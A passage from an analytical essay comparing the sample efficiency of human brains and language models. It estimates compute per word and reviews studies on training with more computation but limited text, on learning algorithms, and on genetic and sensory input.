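Mordecki cites no source for the counts, but they can be checked. To hear a billion words in 20 years, a person would have to hear about 137,000 a day, which takes 15 hours at 150 words per minute. Hearing a hundred million takes an hour and a half a day, so most people are probably nearer the lower figure. The figure for machines matches the length of LLM-jp-4's training text.

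Some of the extra text goes toward teaching a model more than any one person knows, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming. A model that had to learn only what one adult knows might need much less text, so the ratio of 10,000 or more exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency by an unknown amount.

People also get far less text per unit of computation. Dividing the brain's lifetime compute by the number of words, and a model's training compute by the number of tokens, gives:

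brain at 10^15 FLOP/s: 10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^9 words = 10^15 FLOP per word

model trained with 10^26 FLOP: 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^13 tokens = 10^13 FLOP per token

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP per word, for 10^9 words | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 100 times more |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 100,000 times more |
| 10^21 | 10^21 | 100,000,000 times more |

Each number is ten times higher for someone who has encountered only 10^8 words. So even by the usual estimate, the brain uses 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per word as the model. Computation per word would be equal only if the brain ran at 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s, which is at or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

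Much of the brain's computation serves vision, movement and other tasks. If only 1 per cent of it served language, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 10^13 FLOP for each of 10^9 words, the same amount per word as the model. But 1 per cent is probably too low, because a child who hears "cup" while looking at one uses vision to learn the word. The right share to count lies somewhere between 1 and 100 per cent, and nobody knows where.

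This weakens the case for hidden computation. Even if people need so few words because they do more computation with each one, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s may already do that. Their sample efficiency is therefore no reason to raise the estimate, unless the benefit appears only at a much higher ratio of computation to words.

### More computation on the same text

Several teams have tested what happens when a model gets more computation but no more text. They did so because the compute used in pretraining is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of fourfold a year for pretraining compute and 3 per cent a year for web text.

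The researchers gave their models only 200 million tokens, close to the number of words a young person has heard or read. With ordinary methods, training a larger model or repeating the text more times improved predictions of new text at first, then made them worse because the model had begun to memorise its training text. The researchers reduced this problem by strengthening weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

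An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each predicted new text as well as the ordinary method would have with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues extended curves fitted to their results and estimated that an infinite number of infinitely large models would raise this gain only to 5.17 times, while a single infinitely large model would reach 2.29 times.

They got a larger gain, 17.5 times, when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text slightly outscored a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. But part of the gain came from better settings. Smaller batches of text raised a single model's average score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and the full ensemble scored 40.6. The model had also learned a great deal before the experiment, so it was more like an adult taking up a new subject than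 a child learning to talk.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) made many more passes over a smaller text. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, saving a new version every two passes. Each version learned partly by imitating the one before it, and a weighted average of the versions made the final predictions. The table shows how much data a standard training program would need for the same result. Mandal and colleagues published the last three multiples, and the first two are calculated here from their reference curve.

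| Passes over the text | Method | Error on new text | Equivalent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model | 3.802 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | One model | 3.365 | 4.0 times |
| 256 | Eight separate models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 10 times |
| 256 | q0 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| 960 | q0 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

After 960 passes, the combined model answered 49 per cent of questions correctly on a multiple-choice school science test, where guessing would get about 25 per cent. A teenager who had encountered as many words would presumably do much better.

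*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports that individual models did best after roughly 9 to 14 passes over 10 to 100 million tokens, then got worse. Ensembling delayed the decline. An ensemble of four models also clearly beat a single model twice as wide that used the same amount of computation, so how a developer uses computation matters as well as how much they use.

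The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, sets a similar problem. Teams train language models on at most 100 million words, about what a child has heard by early adolescence. After the 2024 round, the organisers reported a strong relationship between the FLOPs used in training and the average score. This supports the view that computation can partly replace data, though the teams that used the most computation may also have had the best methods. The best entry that year, GPT-BERT, changed the method by training one network both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

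### Giving a model a lifetime of computation

The longest q0 run is a convenient starting point, because its text was about as long as a person's lower total:

6 × 1.8 × 10^9 parameters × 10^8 tokens × 960 passes ≈ 10^21 FLOP

The true figure is perhaps two or three times higher, because the model ran some of its layers repeatedly. At the usual estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^21 operations in 12 days and a thousand times as many in a lifetime. So a guess at how well the model would do with a thousand times more computation is also a guess at how well it would do with a human lifetime's worth.

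The results suggest two rates of improvement. Between 1 and 960 passes, the equivalent data rose from 2.3 to 12.9 times, a 5.6-fold gain. This rate overstates the effect of computation, because the methods also improved. Between the last two rows of the table, the number of passes rose 3.75-fold, but the equivalent data rose only 8 per cent. If that slower rate continued, a thousandfold increase in passes would raise the equivalent data by about 50 per cent.

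| Total computation | Brain that performs this in a lifetime | Equivalent data at the slower rate | At the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | | 12.9 times (measured) | 12.9 times (measured) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP/s | 19 times | 70 times |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 30 times | 400 times |
| 10^30 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP/s | 40 times | 2,000 times |

No combination reaches the factor of 10,000 to 100,000 between people and models, even at the highest brain estimate. Extending a trend across nine powers of ten is very speculative, and these were small models, but the available theory also suggests a limit. Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified kind of network and found that, with the amount of data and model size fixed, extra computation reduces the error towards a floor but does not lower the floor itself. In their three cases, a thousandfold increase in computation would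 divide the remaining distance to that floor by about 6, 16 or 1,000.

All this applies to particular ways of using computation. A model that keeps rereading a text soon stops learning from it, while a person may think about one sentence for an hour, test it against experience and draw conclusions the text doesn't state. Reinforcement learning already improves models without any new text. A better method of this kind might keep using computation to improve skill long after rereading stopped helping, and a defender of high estimates of the brain's computation could reasonably say that the brain has one. The explanation would then depend on the learning method as much as on the number of operations.

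### Better learning rules

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience for its bearing on AI safety, thinks people still do better mainly because of the brain's learning algorithms. He regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit on what a machine with human-level intelligence would need to run, so he thinks AI needs algorithms that programmers have yet to discover, rather than more hardware.

Image recognition shows how this could work. A convolutional network reuses its weights across a picture, so once it learns to detect an edge in one place, it can detect that edge anywhere. A fully connected network has separate weights for every position, so in a 100-by-100-pixel picture it may have to learn the same edge at thousands of positions. The convolutional network needs fewer examples and fewer operations. Byrnes points out that if the brain were convolutional, scientists who knew only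 fully connected networks might find many similarities between the two and be puzzled mostly by how quickly the brain learned.

Some of his critics reply that the brain's enormous number of synapses may explain how it learns from so little. Kim and colleagues found some support for this, as larger models got more out of the same text once weight decay was strong enough. But they estimated that a single model of any size could gain at most 2.29 times. Changing the method can also greatly reduce the computation needed. q0 needed only 56 passes to match the ensemble of eight models, which had used 256.

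Byrnes's explanation is weakened by the fact that nobody has identified the algorithm, since an unknown algorithm can account for any human advantage, just as unknown computation can. But the two explanations make different predictions. If Byrnes is right, better methods should sometimes produce a jump in sample efficiency on existing hardware, whereas if computation is the bottleneck, new methods should keep failing until more powerful hardware is available.

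### What genes and senses supply

People may also need less data because they inherit some of what they know. Many animals can walk within hours of birth, so genes can clearly prepare a brain for movement. For language, the size of the genome limits how much inherited knowledge could help. The genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits. A billion words hold about the same amount, at six characters per word, counting the space, and one bit per character. Even if the whole genome stored knowledge about language and the world, it would only double what a person gets from words. A model's 10^13 tokens, at about four characters each, hold around 4 × 10^13 bits, thousands of times more than the genome and those words combined.

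Most of the genome has nothing to do with language. Chimpanzees don't learn to talk even when people raise them, and their DNA differs from ours at only about 1 per cent of the positions that can be matched up. That difference amounts to some 7.5 megabytes, which is too little for a ready-made store of knowledge but plenty for a learning rule. The program that defines a convolutional network takes up a few kilobytes and can reduce the number of training examples needed by millions. The inheritance explanation is therefore most plausible as a version of Byrnes's explanation in which evolution found the algorithm. This version predicts that a network with the right initial structure would learn from few words without needing more compute to run.

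The last explanation is that people only seem to learn from little data, because words are a tiny part of what they take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, or 10^18 bits over 10^9 seconds. A model trained on 10^13 tokens, at 16 bits each, receives 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so a person receives about 6,000 times as much raw data.

Counting all of this input reverses the earlier comparison. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs a million operations per bit of sensory input, while a model trained with 10^26 FLOP performs about 6 × 10^11 per bit of text. The brain would have to run at almost 10^21 FLOP/s to match that. But most sensory data repeats what came a moment before, so a bit from the eye carries far less new information than a bit of text.

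People born blind are the best evidence against sensory data being the main reason people learn language from so few words. They miss the largest stream of sensory data and still learn to speak and reason normally, without needing thousands of times more words. If sensory data is the main reason, a model trained on video, sound and touch should learn language from far less text than a text-only model that uses the same amount of computation. Sensory experience could matter more for physical skill, where touch and movement supply information that text leaves out.
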